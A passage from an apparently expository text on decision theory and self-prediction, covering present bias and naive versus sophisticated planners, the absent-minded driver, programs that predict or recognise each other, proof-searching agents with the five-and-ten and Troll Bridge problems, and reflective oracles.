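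What people learn from a failure depends on what they believed about their future tastes. A person who is certain that her β is 0.8 has no explanation when she refuses a task she expected to do. Someone who thinks that her tastes have either changed for good or not at all learns from a single refusal that they have changed for good. Someone who thinks that her tastes may change independently on each occasion, with a probability she is sure of, learns nothing from one refusal. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that probabilistic beliefs would change their main results much, as long as people still underestimate their bias on average, and consider it more important that people never fully learn how biased they are.

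### When self-knowledge helps and when it hurts

Procrastination shows why they may be right. Suppose a task has a disutility of 6 on whichever day she does it, and its later benefit is 20 if she does it today and falls by 1 with each day of delay. With a β of 0.5, doing it today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 20 = 4, and doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (19 − 6) = 6.5. A naive person is sure she will do it tomorrow, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and keeps waiting until the task is no longer worth doing.

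A sophisticated person works backwards. Today is day 0, and we assume she does the task when she is indifferent between doing it and waiting. The last day she would do it is day 8, when it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 12 = 0. From day 3 to day 7, she would rather wait for day 8. On day 2, doing it at once and waiting for day 8 are both worth 3, so she does it that day.

A partially naive person with a β̂ of 0.8 expects never to delay by more than two days at a time, but she never does the task. She can also put it off forever if her beliefs about later days are probabilistic. As she sees it today, doing the task after d days is worth 7 − d/2, which is more than the 4 she gets from doing it today if d is below 6. If she gives herself a one in four chance of doing it on any later day, she expects to wait about four days, so she still puts it off. She would do it today only if she thought the daily chance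 was below about one in six.

Extra options can lead a person to procrastinate. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that she might immediately put her savings into a retirement plan with one investment option, but delay if there are several, because she always intends to work out the best one soon. She plans the task with the highest long-run value, but whether she ever does it depends mostly on how its immediate burden compares with the loss from a short delay. People may therefore procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones.

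Accurate self-prediction can also do harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, find that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people take immediate rewards too early. Suppose someone with a β of 0.5 can have one treat, worth 3 today, 5 tomorrow or 8 the day after. Tomorrow she will take the 5, because the 8 will then seem worth only 4. A naive person doesn't foresee this, so she waits today for the 8 and ends up with the 5. A sophisticated person knows that waiting will get her only the 5, which is worth 2.5 to her today, so she takes the 3.

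If she assigns probability t to holding out tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.5 × (5(1 − t) + 8t) = 2.5 + 1.5t today, so she will wait if t is above one third. Her optimism is mistaken, but because of it she gets 5 instead of 3.

### Selling to people who misjudge themselves

Other people can profit from such mistakes. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once, for at most $6. After the first game, however, he will be willing to pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino lets him either pay $6 per game or play the first game free, with the option of ten more for $49.99. A fully naive visitor takes the free game, expecting to stop there, and then pays for the other ten. A fully sophisticated visitor chooses to pay $6 per game because he knows this price will stop him after one.

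The example has only these two types, but Eliaz and Spiegler's formula also covers visitors in between. If the extra games are worth nothing to such a visitor beforehand, he values the free-game offer at 6 − 49.99(1 − θ), where 1 − θ is the chance he gives to getting hooked, and values paying $6 for one game at 0. He will take the offer if he thinks that chance is below about 12 per cent.

The casino and the visitor disagree, like the two people in Aumann's example who each expected to win, but their disagreement is about the visitor's own behaviour. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the casino is right. The visitor may not realise that the casino knows better, or he may think that its experience with other customers doesn't apply to him. Under the profit-maximising contracts, all fairly sophisticated customers get the same offer, which commits them to what they now want. The firm earns more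 from the other customers the more naive they are.

### How well people predict themselves

Demand for commitment is evidence that people expect trouble from their later selves, but it is a poor measure of how much trouble they expect. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, survey models in which resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. Suppose a person is certain to do a task worth 2, but resisting the urge to skip it lowers her payoff by 1. She would give up 1 to remove the temptation, as much as someone who expects to fail half the time. Dekel and Lipman prove more generally that any pattern of commitment choices that fits the self-control model of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer also fits a model with random temptation. To tell the two models apart, researchers must also observe what people do when they haven't committed.

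Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari, who offered people $100 or a later payment of $110. When he moved both payments further into the future, 65 per cent of them switched from the smaller payment to the larger. He then let these people commit to the larger payment in advance. When commitment was free, 61.5 per cent accepted, but only 17.9 per cent did when it cost $2. Those who refused to pay may have expected to wait for the larger payment anyway, or they may have valued it only slightly more. In a field experiment by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 28.8 per cent of people accepted a savings account that restricted withdrawals and paid no extra interest. Women who accepted were more likely to have shown the kind of reversal Casari found, but the link was not statistically significant for men.

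Gym contracts provide evidence of overoptimism. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They therefore paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. A sophisticated person might choose the flat fee because it makes each further visit free, which encourages her to go. But that doesn't explain why people with monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to cancel each month, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed for a year. The monthly members seem to have overestimated how promptly they would cancel.

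Accepting a commitment can also be a mistake. In a gym experiment that Mariana Carrera and colleagues published in 2022, many people accepted contracts that rewarded them only if they went often, and many also accepted contracts that rewarded them only if they went rarely. Some of the demand for commitment therefore came from confusion or careless choices rather than an accurate forecast of weak will.

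A more direct method is to ask people to predict their choices and compare the predictions with what they do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. They also predicted their later choices about immediate work, and these predictions imply that they understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias. On average, they behaved as if they expected a β of about 0.96. Another version of the paper's abstract gives the share as 9 to 18 per cent.

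This is good evidence that people underestimate their bias, but it doesn't show how they get it wrong. A participant who is certain that her bias will be a quarter of its true size makes roughly the same average prediction as one who thinks she has a one-in-four chance of having the full bias and otherwise will have none. An experimenter would have to ask participants how likely they are to choose different numbers of tasks, or measure how demand for commitment changes with its price, to distinguish the two.

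In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found much better self-prediction among a payday lender's customers. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three quarters were right on average, though individual borrowers may still have misjudged their own chances. Borrowers would also pay extra for an incentive to stay out of debt, which suggests that they saw a conflict between their present and future wishes. A payday borrower faces the same decision every few weeks and can hardly overlook the result, whereas a participant who completes slightly fewer tasks than she predicted may never notice.

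People may also doubt their later memory or organisation. *Intertemporal planning with subjective uncertainty* argues that people who choose a lower payment aren't necessarily making a mistake, since they may be unsure that they will do what is needed to get the higher one. Suppose a shopper can save 30 by delaying payment for a year, but will pay 200 more than she would today if she forgets the deadline. She should pay at once if she thinks she has more than a 13 per cent chance of forgetting, even if her tastes will stay the same.

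### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting creates a deeper problem when an agent can't tell which of its choices it is making. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined a driver who leaves a bar and follows a road with two junctions that look the same. At either one, he can't tell whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 if he exits at the first junction, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he drives past both.

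Because the junctions form a single information set, the driver's strategy must be the same at both. If he can't randomise, he can only exit at the first junction and get 0, or drive past both and get 1. At the bar, he therefore plans to keep driving. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Since exiting at the second junction would give him 4, exiting now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than 1. His tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, because he knew he would reach a junction. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) think the puzzle is strongest in this form.

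If he can randomise and continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff at the bar is

4p(1 − p) + p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when he continues at each junction with probability p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. In 300 trips with this strategy, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times. Since 300 of these 500 arrivals are at the first junction, he can assign probability 0.6 to being there whenever he reaches a junction. Whether he should then stick to his plan depends on what he assumes about his choice at the other junction.

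Suppose he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, whatever he does now. If he exits, his expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, it is 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

Suppose he assumes instead that any change he makes now will also apply at the second junction, if that still lies ahead. If this junction is the first with probability 0.6, choosing a new p is worth

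0.6 × (4p(1 − p) + p²) + 0.4 × (4(1 − p) + p)

If the driver thinks the probability that he is at the first junction is 0.6, keeping p, his probability of continuing, at 2/3 is worth 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. However, if he had planned on 1/3, he would reach the second junction less often, so 0.6 would be too low. In general, the probability that he is at the first junction is 1/(1 + p), where p is the value he planned on. If he calculates the probability this way, p = 4/9 is the only strategy he won't want to change.

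| Assumption about the other junction | Stable probability of continuing | Expected payoff at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| His choice there stays fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| His choice there, if still ahead, changes with this one | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended the assumption that the driver's choice at the other junction is fixed. They argued that he can decide only what to do at his current junction, although he knows that the same reasoning applies at the other. He can coordinate the two choices only at the bar. Itzhak Gilboa reached the same answer by treating the driver as two separate agents, either of whom could come first. Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues. It gives an average payoff of 2, which the driver can't achieve because he can't give his two selves different roles.

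Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious to assume that a change of mind happens only once when identical circumstances will come up again. They ask why the driver should expect to choose differently next time if he has the same reasons. They don't insist that he must expect to choose the same way, and conclude that the usual description of such a problem doesn't determine which assumption is correct.

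They also describe a case where the other assumption fits better. A program works out the driver's strategy at each junction, and he can replace it with one that continues with a fixed probability from then on. His present choice then affects what happens at the next junction. If nothing carries the change forward, the argument for 4/9 must treat his present choice as evidence about his later one. But a later choice made for the same reasons would resemble his present one without being caused by it, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins.

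The driver's beliefs about where he is also matter. At p = 2/3, the trip is worth 4/3 to him at the bar but 1.6 at a junction, so at a junction he would refuse an offer he had considered fair at the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern attribute the difference to how he weights trips, since a trip that reaches both junctions counts twice. If he instead divides the weight of each such trip between its two junctions, the trip is worth the same at a junction as at the bar. If he also treats his choice as applying at both junctions, he again chooses p = 2/3.

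### Causal reasoning about where one is

The driver can therefore reason causally, hold his other choice fixed and still follow the best plan, if he assigns credences to the junctions by generalised thirding. Under this rule, the credence in being at a certain point is proportional to the expected number of times the agent will be there. Piccione and Rubinstein proved the result more generally for problems in which all the choices come from the same forgetful agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same rule to extend the result to predictors and other people whose behaviour depends on the agent's.

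In one version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction is right 75 per cent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random, and if it lands tails, he simulates the agent and copies its choice. The agent chooses once after heads but twice after tails, in the simulation and in reality, so it gives a probability of one third to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box adds 1,000,000 to the real agent's payoff, and otherwise taking one box loses 1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by about 332,667 on average, even for a causal reasoner.

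Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent can reason as if it might be a simulation even when no simulation exists. Neal had suggested something similar for cases where the predictor does run simulations. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates.

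In one version, medication makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, the override probability. If she decides to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability m = 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate with probability m on both occasions. Her expected payoff is then 2 + m, which is 2.9 if she decides to cooperate and 2.1 if she decides to defect. A causal reasoner who is certain that she is Dorothea would defect, because that gains her 2 whatever Theodora does. But if she thinks it likely enough that she is part of the process that determines Theodora's choices, causal reasoning can support cooperation.

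Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. A causal reasoner then never has a reason to abandon the policy that is best in advance. If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make someone else's behaviour jump, then in some problems no reasonable theory of this kind works.

Under this result, causal reasoning permits the best policy but sometimes permits others too. In another version of the example, without the medication, Theodora's behaviour depends on Dorothea's in a more complicated way. Causal reasoning then permits Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, with a probability of about 0.36, or never. Her expected payoff is about 2.19 under the first policy and about 2.08 if she never cooperates. Cooperating with probability 0.36 gives her about 1.68, the lowest payoff of any policy, but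 once she expects to follow it, she has no reason to change.

The credences are also hard to interpret when nobody runs a simulation. In this version, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times at each choice and usually followed the majority. Two choices by Theodora would involve six simulations, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being one of them. But Theodora would behave the same way if she ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it, which would raise the probability to 8/9. Since both models permit Dorothea exactly the same policies, her credence looks more like a method of calculation than a belief about where she is.

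## Programs that reason about their own output

A predictor that simulates an agent can finish only if the agent isn't simulating the predictor at the same time. When both are programs that can read each other's code, nothing guarantees this. A program that runs itself to predict its own output has the same problem. A predictor might avoid the problem by working out a program's output without running it, but the diagonal argument proves that no such method is right about every program.

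### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone has written a program called Predict. It reads the text of any program that shows heads or tails, always finishes, and returns the face that the program will show. Anyone can then write a second program, Contrary, which has three steps:

1. Write out the full text of Contrary.
2. Run Predict on that text.
3. Show the opposite of the face that Predict returned.

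Contrary shows tails if Predict returns heads, and heads if Predict returns tails. Predict is wrong in both cases and could avoid the error only by never returning an answer. So no program that always finishes can correctly predict every program that can run it.

The first step is for a program to obtain its own text. In a 2020 lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare presents the recursion theorem, by which any program can do this even if the programming language has no command for it. A program can't contain a complete copy of its text, since it would have to be longer than itself, so it stores only part of the text and rebuilds the rest. For example, it can consist of some instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. When the instructions write out the quoted part twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, the result is the whole program.

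Anyone can predict what Contrary will do by running Predict and reversing the answer. By this argument, every predictor gets some program wrong, but a different predictor may get that program right, especially if it has more time. If Predict needs 1,000 steps, Contrary needs slightly more, so a predictor with 2,000 steps can run Contrary and report the result.

A predictor can also stay accurate by not revealing its prediction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that if an agent does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it, an accurate predictor can't tell it anything. There is no fixed point, meaning no prediction that is correct once announced. If the agent instead does whatever it is told, heads and tails are both fixed points, and the predictor controls the agent by choosing which one to announce.

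### Matching pennies between two programs

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, used this kind of reasoning against the idea of a perfectly rational player. He imagined players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A perfectly rational machine should be able to predict its opponent from that description. A universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can do this when it isn't playing. But it can't play and also predict every opponent perfectly, because some opponents will be running it.

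In matching pennies, at most one player can have a program that makes a best response to every program it plays against. If both players had one and the two programs played each other, each program's choice would be a best response to the other's. The two choices would then form an equilibrium, which is impossible because no pair of definite choices in matching pennies is an equilibrium.

When programs play matching pennies, who wins depends on a detail that game theory normally leaves out. Rubinstein notes that a program may never finish, so the rules have to specify a default act for that case. Suppose the matcher's program simulates its opponent's and copies the result, while the opponent's program simulates the matcher's and reverses the result. Each simulation starts another, so neither program finishes and both players show their default faces. The matcher wins if those faces are the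 same, and the opponent wins if they differ.

| Default faces | Result if neither program finishes | Player who can have a perfect program |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The coins match | The matcher |
| Different | The coins differ | Her opponent |

If the defaults are the same, the copying program can't lose. Either the opponent's program finishes and the matcher copies its face, or it doesn't finish and the defaults match. If the defaults differ, the reversing program can't lose, for the same reason.

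Rubinstein proves more generally that both players can have perfect programs if their default acts form a Nash equilibrium. He doubts, however, that we can learn much about bounded rationality from the absence of a perfect program in other games. In his view, simpler limits on time, memory and observation cause the interesting difficulties.

*Will AI Trade?* (2025) studies players whose computing power restricts how complex their strategies can be. The players reach an equilibrium only if one has slightly more power than the other, while players of equal power may keep adjusting to each other. If players can also choose to use less power than they have, matching pennies has no equilibrium. In *The IMP game* (2016), one program tries to learn to copy another that tries not to be copied. The copier has a winning strategy, even though the two roles look symmetrical.

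Programs can use chance to avoid circular prediction. A program that tosses a coin its opponent can't foresee needs no prediction. Reflective oracles, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) explains, let programs query their own behaviour in a way that avoids the diagonal argument. Kovarik and colleagues (2024) instead add chance to the simulations. Their agents watch a simulation of their own situation before they act, the simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, but each simulation has a small probability of failing. If that probability is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the resulting game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly. Cooperation can therefore be stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent that is tempted to defect may be inside a simulation that others are watching.

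### Recognising a copy of oneself

A program can also cooperate without simulating anything. Rubinstein compares three rules for a Prisoner's Dilemma:

- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" doesn't determine an act when both players use it, since they could both cooperate or both defect.
- "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know the other's intentions, which depend on the player's own act.
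- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" works, provided that a program can recognise itself.

A program can recognize an exact copy of itself by using the same trick that lets Contrary write out its own text. Suppose Doug and Ed, the colleagues who compete for a prize, both submit a program that makes a normal effort against an exact copy of itself and an extra effort against anything else. They get 2 each. If Doug submits any other program, Ed's program makes an extra effort and Doug gets at most 1. The two copies are therefore in equilibrium, although extra effort dominates normal effort in the original game. The program refers to itself but doesn't predict its own output, because it can compare the two texts without working out what either program will do.

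Comparing texts is a crude test. If Ed adds a blank line to his program, it still behaves the same way as Doug's, but neither program recognises the other. It would be better to cooperate with every program that behaves the same way, but Levine and Szentes (2006) show in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* that this property is undecidable, which means no program can correctly determine whether two Turing machines behave alike in every case.

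No general test can determine whether two players behave alike against every opponent. Given any program M, we can construct two players that each receive a number encoding their opponent's program text. The first always defects. The second reads the number n and runs M for n steps. It cooperates if M has finished by then and defects otherwise. These players behave alike against every opponent exactly when M never finishes, so a general test for equal behaviour could determine whether any given program finishes. The diagonal argument rules this out, because a program could run such a test on itself and make either answer wrong, by stopping if the answer was "never finishes" and running forever if it was "finishes".

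Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, conclude that, in practice, a strategy can respond to identical code but not to code that merely does the same thing. Their working example is a short Windows command file that compares the opponent's file with its own and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They also note that a clever programmer could write a program that a less capable opponent would wrongly take to be the same.

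Recognition doesn't have to be reliable to support cooperation. In Block and Levine's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player receives an alarm with probability p if the two strategies are the same and with probability q if they differ. If both players cooperate unless they receive an alarm, each expects 5 − 4p. Someone who always defects against this strategy expects 6 − 5q. Following it is better if

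q > 0.2 + 0.8p

Without false alarms, players can sustain cooperation if they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a different strategy. With a 10 per cent false alarm rate, they need a 28 per cent chance. If they play twice without false alarms, 10 per cent is enough, because a player who plans to defect only in the second round already risks the other player defecting in the first.

The undecidability result matters for theories that assume better recognition than this. *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 2007) finds that imitation leads to efficient outcomes in the long run if players perfectly recognise each other's behaviour before they interact. With imperfect recognition, outcomes become less efficient as the information gets worse. Perfect recognition is possible for a suitable list of strategies, or for players who can compare texts, but no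 program could provide it for every strategy that a program can carry out.

### Agents that search for proofs

A proof can sometimes establish that two programs with different code behave alike. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that chooses entirely by searching for proofs. The agent has its own code and its environment's code. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it tries to prove, act by act, "If I do this, that outcome will follow." It takes the first act for which it finds a proof. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

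Suppose Doug and Ed both use this agent. The agent starts with the best outcome, 3, which Doug gets only if he makes an extra effort and Ed doesn't. The same program determines both acts, so neither act leads to 3. The agent then considers 2. It can prove that if the program's output is normal effort, both players make a normal effort and get 2, so it chooses normal effort. It has only worked out what follows from each act, without predicting which one it would choose.

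Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of good choice, not as a practical program, because running it would require an infinite search to determine whether a proof exists. It needs a proof that an act leads to a definite outcome, and it won't find one if the environment is random. It may also fail if other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

The larger difficulty is the meaning of "if". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. An agent that can prove it won't take some act can therefore prove that the act would lead to any outcome.

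### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can make an agent get a very easy decision wrong. An agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10, and the environment pays out whatever it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y." If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

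Let P be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The environment pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent didn't take the $10. The second half of P has a false "if" clause, so it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out all this reasoning about the agent's code.
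6. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem limits when a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. If the system can prove "If P has a proof in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. So even a reliable system can't prove such a statement about a sentence it can't settle.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Contrary does. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then P." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S has one. From S and "S has a proof" it can derive P, so P has a proof too. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if S has a proof, then P, which is what S states. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove S, and from S it can prove P.

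The five-and-ten argument contains no false statements. P is true because the agent does take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious". Given the environment's code, the proof amounts to a prediction of the agent's own action. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays 10, while P implies that it pays 0. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the $10. More thought doesn't help the agent, because the proof is correct.

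People seem to avoid the trap. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." That prediction is absurd but harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better one.

The agent in this example treats the two acts differently, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would accept any proof about the two acts and take whichever act looks better. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10 here, because the environment is so simple. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the environment's code gets more complicated. If the environment pays the same amounts through a complicated calculation, the agent may find the spurious proof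 first.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent does better because it starts with the best outcome. Suppose its formal system could prove that the agent won't take the $5. The system could then also prove "If I take the $5, I get $10." If the agent found this proof first, it would take the $5, and the system would have proved something false. So either the agent has already found an act that leads to the best outcome, or there is no act that the system can prove the agent won't take.

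The protection doesn't extend to reasoning about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, worth 1, when it could have chosen Medium, worth 2, or High, worth 3. Suppose someone uses their method to find the program's best choice. It can be proved that the program doesn't choose Medium, so it can also be proved that if the program chooses Medium, it gets the best outcome. If the method checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

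### Acting against proofs about oneself

One repair, called the chicken rule, is to make the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Before comparing its options, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10 immediately.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks the argument at the second step. Suppose again that P has a proof. Together with the environment's code, P implies that the agent won't take the $10. The agent finds this out, so it takes the $10 and gets 10, which makes P false. The system can no longer prove "If P has a proof, then P is true", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

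Under the chicken rule, the agent takes any act that its formal system proves it won't take, which makes it a Contrary to that system. By the diagonal argument, the system then can't prove that the agent won't take an act, unless the system is inconsistent. The result resembles Levi's weak thesis, which says that a deliberating agent must treat all its options as serious possibilities. Levi's thesis is a requirement on rational belief, whereas the chicken rule governs how the agent acts. The rule excludes certainty about the present choice, but the agent could still think that it will probably take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, to produce exploration that the agent can't foresee.

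The Troll Bridge problem shows a drawback of the chicken rule. An agent is deciding whether to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying behind is worth 0. The agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it proves that it won't. Otherwise, it stays behind if it proves that crossing leads to −10, and crosses if it proves that crossing leads to 10.

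Let Q be "If I cross, I get −10." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose Q has a proof.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I would normally stay behind after finding a proof of Q, so only the chicken rule can have made me cross.
3. The rule applies only if I proved that I wouldn't cross. But I did cross, and my system can prove that too by following my code.
4. My system has then proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
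5. Therefore, if Q has a proof, Q is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof.

The agent doesn't cross and gets 0. If its formal system is consistent, as everyone expects of Peano arithmetic, it could have crossed safely and got 10. It can't rely on this, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent treats crossing as a sign that its reasoning has broken down, but it would be one only because the agent has already concluded that it shouldn't cross.

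Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Under the usual definition of conditional probability, an agent that is certain of Q and gives crossing some positive probability must be certain of getting −10 given that it crosses. One proposed solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities, which Hájek has defended for other reasons. The agent could then expect to cross safely if it crossed, despite the proof. But its expectations about each act would no longer have to follow from what it can prove, so something else would have to keep them accurate.

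### Uncertainty about the hardware

A program may know its own code perfectly and still be unsure what it will do, because the machine running it could fail. The chance of such a failure, called an override probability, keeps every action possible. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this helps much, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it does.

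They also describe a robot that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged robot would probably do other harmful things as well. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. With probability 0.001, damage sends the robot right and leads to a result of −100. If r is the probability that the robot goes right by its own decision, the expected value given that it goes right is

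(10r − 0.1) / (r + 0.001)

This is more than 5 only if r is above 0.021. If the robot is sure it will decide to go left, r is zero and the right path seems worth −100. So it goes left, and its prediction turns out to be correct. If it had started with an r above 0.021, it would have gone right and doubled its payoff.

The mistake is to judge a decision by what happens when a malfunction produces the same act. Gal and Pfeffer's networks avoid this because they represent the agent's decision separately from its action. Deciding to go right is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.89, and deciding to go left is worth 0.999 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.895. But this calculation assumes that the robot can work out what would happen if it decided to go right. A program with access to its own code may be able to prove that it will decide to go left, and uncertainty about its hardware doesn't weaken that proof. The five-and-ten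 problem then applies to the decision itself.

### Alternatives to impossible possibilities

A program seems to need a logical counterfactual to evaluate an act that its code rules out. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a fixed calculation had a different result. Soares and Fallenstein think that a good decision theory may need such claims, but they aren't sure that a satisfactory general method for finding them exists. If an algorithm returned something other than its actual output, it is unclear which laws of logic it would break and what else would change.

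Jessica Taylor argues for doing without logical counterfactuals and has considered two ways to do so. In the first, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is choosing, it doesn't know what it will do, so several acts are possible from its point of view. Like a proof-based agent, it works out what must follow from each act and takes the one with the best outcome. Once it knows which act it took, all its conditional statements about the other acts are true only because their "if" clauses are false.

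This approach requires the agent to be uncertain what it will do until it acts. It therefore comes closest to the view of Levi and Spohn that agents don't predict their own choices. But the agent may become certain too early, and it can then reason itself into taking the $5. To prevent this, it still needs something like the chicken rule, which introduces the Troll Bridge problem. Agents also have difficulty judging whether another agent chose well, because an onlooker with more computing time may already know what the other agent will do, and then has no useful statements left about the alternatives.

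Taylor's second proposal lets an agent treat its source code as uncertain. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, and code A takes the $5. If the robot took the $10, its code could not have been A, so it would have read something else. The robot can therefore imagine taking the $10 without imagining that A returns an impossible result. Even with a proof that A takes the $5, it can still evaluate taking the $10, because the proof doesn't apply to a robot with different code.

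The objection is that a world in which the robot has different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose a robot has chosen between two paths many times, and has learned that left yields 10 and right yields 5. Its code maximises its payoff, so if it now went right, somebody must have given it unusual code. Perhaps people who write such code tend to live in unusual worlds. If the robot thinks that right yields 5 in nine out of ten of those worlds and 100 in the tenth, it expects an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 from going right. That is more than the 10 it expects from going left, so it goes right and gets 5.

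Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require something even odder, that a program built to maximise its payoff calculates correctly and still picks the worse path. Someone who sees a robot go right, Taylor argues, would more sensibly conclude that it isn't a pure maximiser. That is a fair inference for an onlooker, but the robot is using it to decide. It treats its choice as evidence about what kind of agent it is, which Taylor acknowledges resembles evidential decision theory. The robot can still predict itself under this proposal by reading its code, A, and calculating that A goes left. It only has to give up the assumption that its code would still be A if it went right.

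## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

Taylor's robot could imagine taking another path because it treated its own source code as uncertain. An agent can go further by starting with no settled view of how it makes decisions and learning about itself from its past actions, much as it would learn about another agent. But its predictions influence what it does, and other agents may be learning to predict it at the same time, so everyone's predictions have to remain correct after everyone has acted on them. The diagonal argument shows that no program that always finishes can correctly predict every program that can run it. Theorists therefore start from an idealised predictor that sometimes answers at random.

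### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult while they run. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, which outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

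Suppose Contrary queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If its probability of outputting 1 is above ½, the oracle always answers yes. Contrary then never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If the probability is below ½, the oracle always answers no. Contrary then always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
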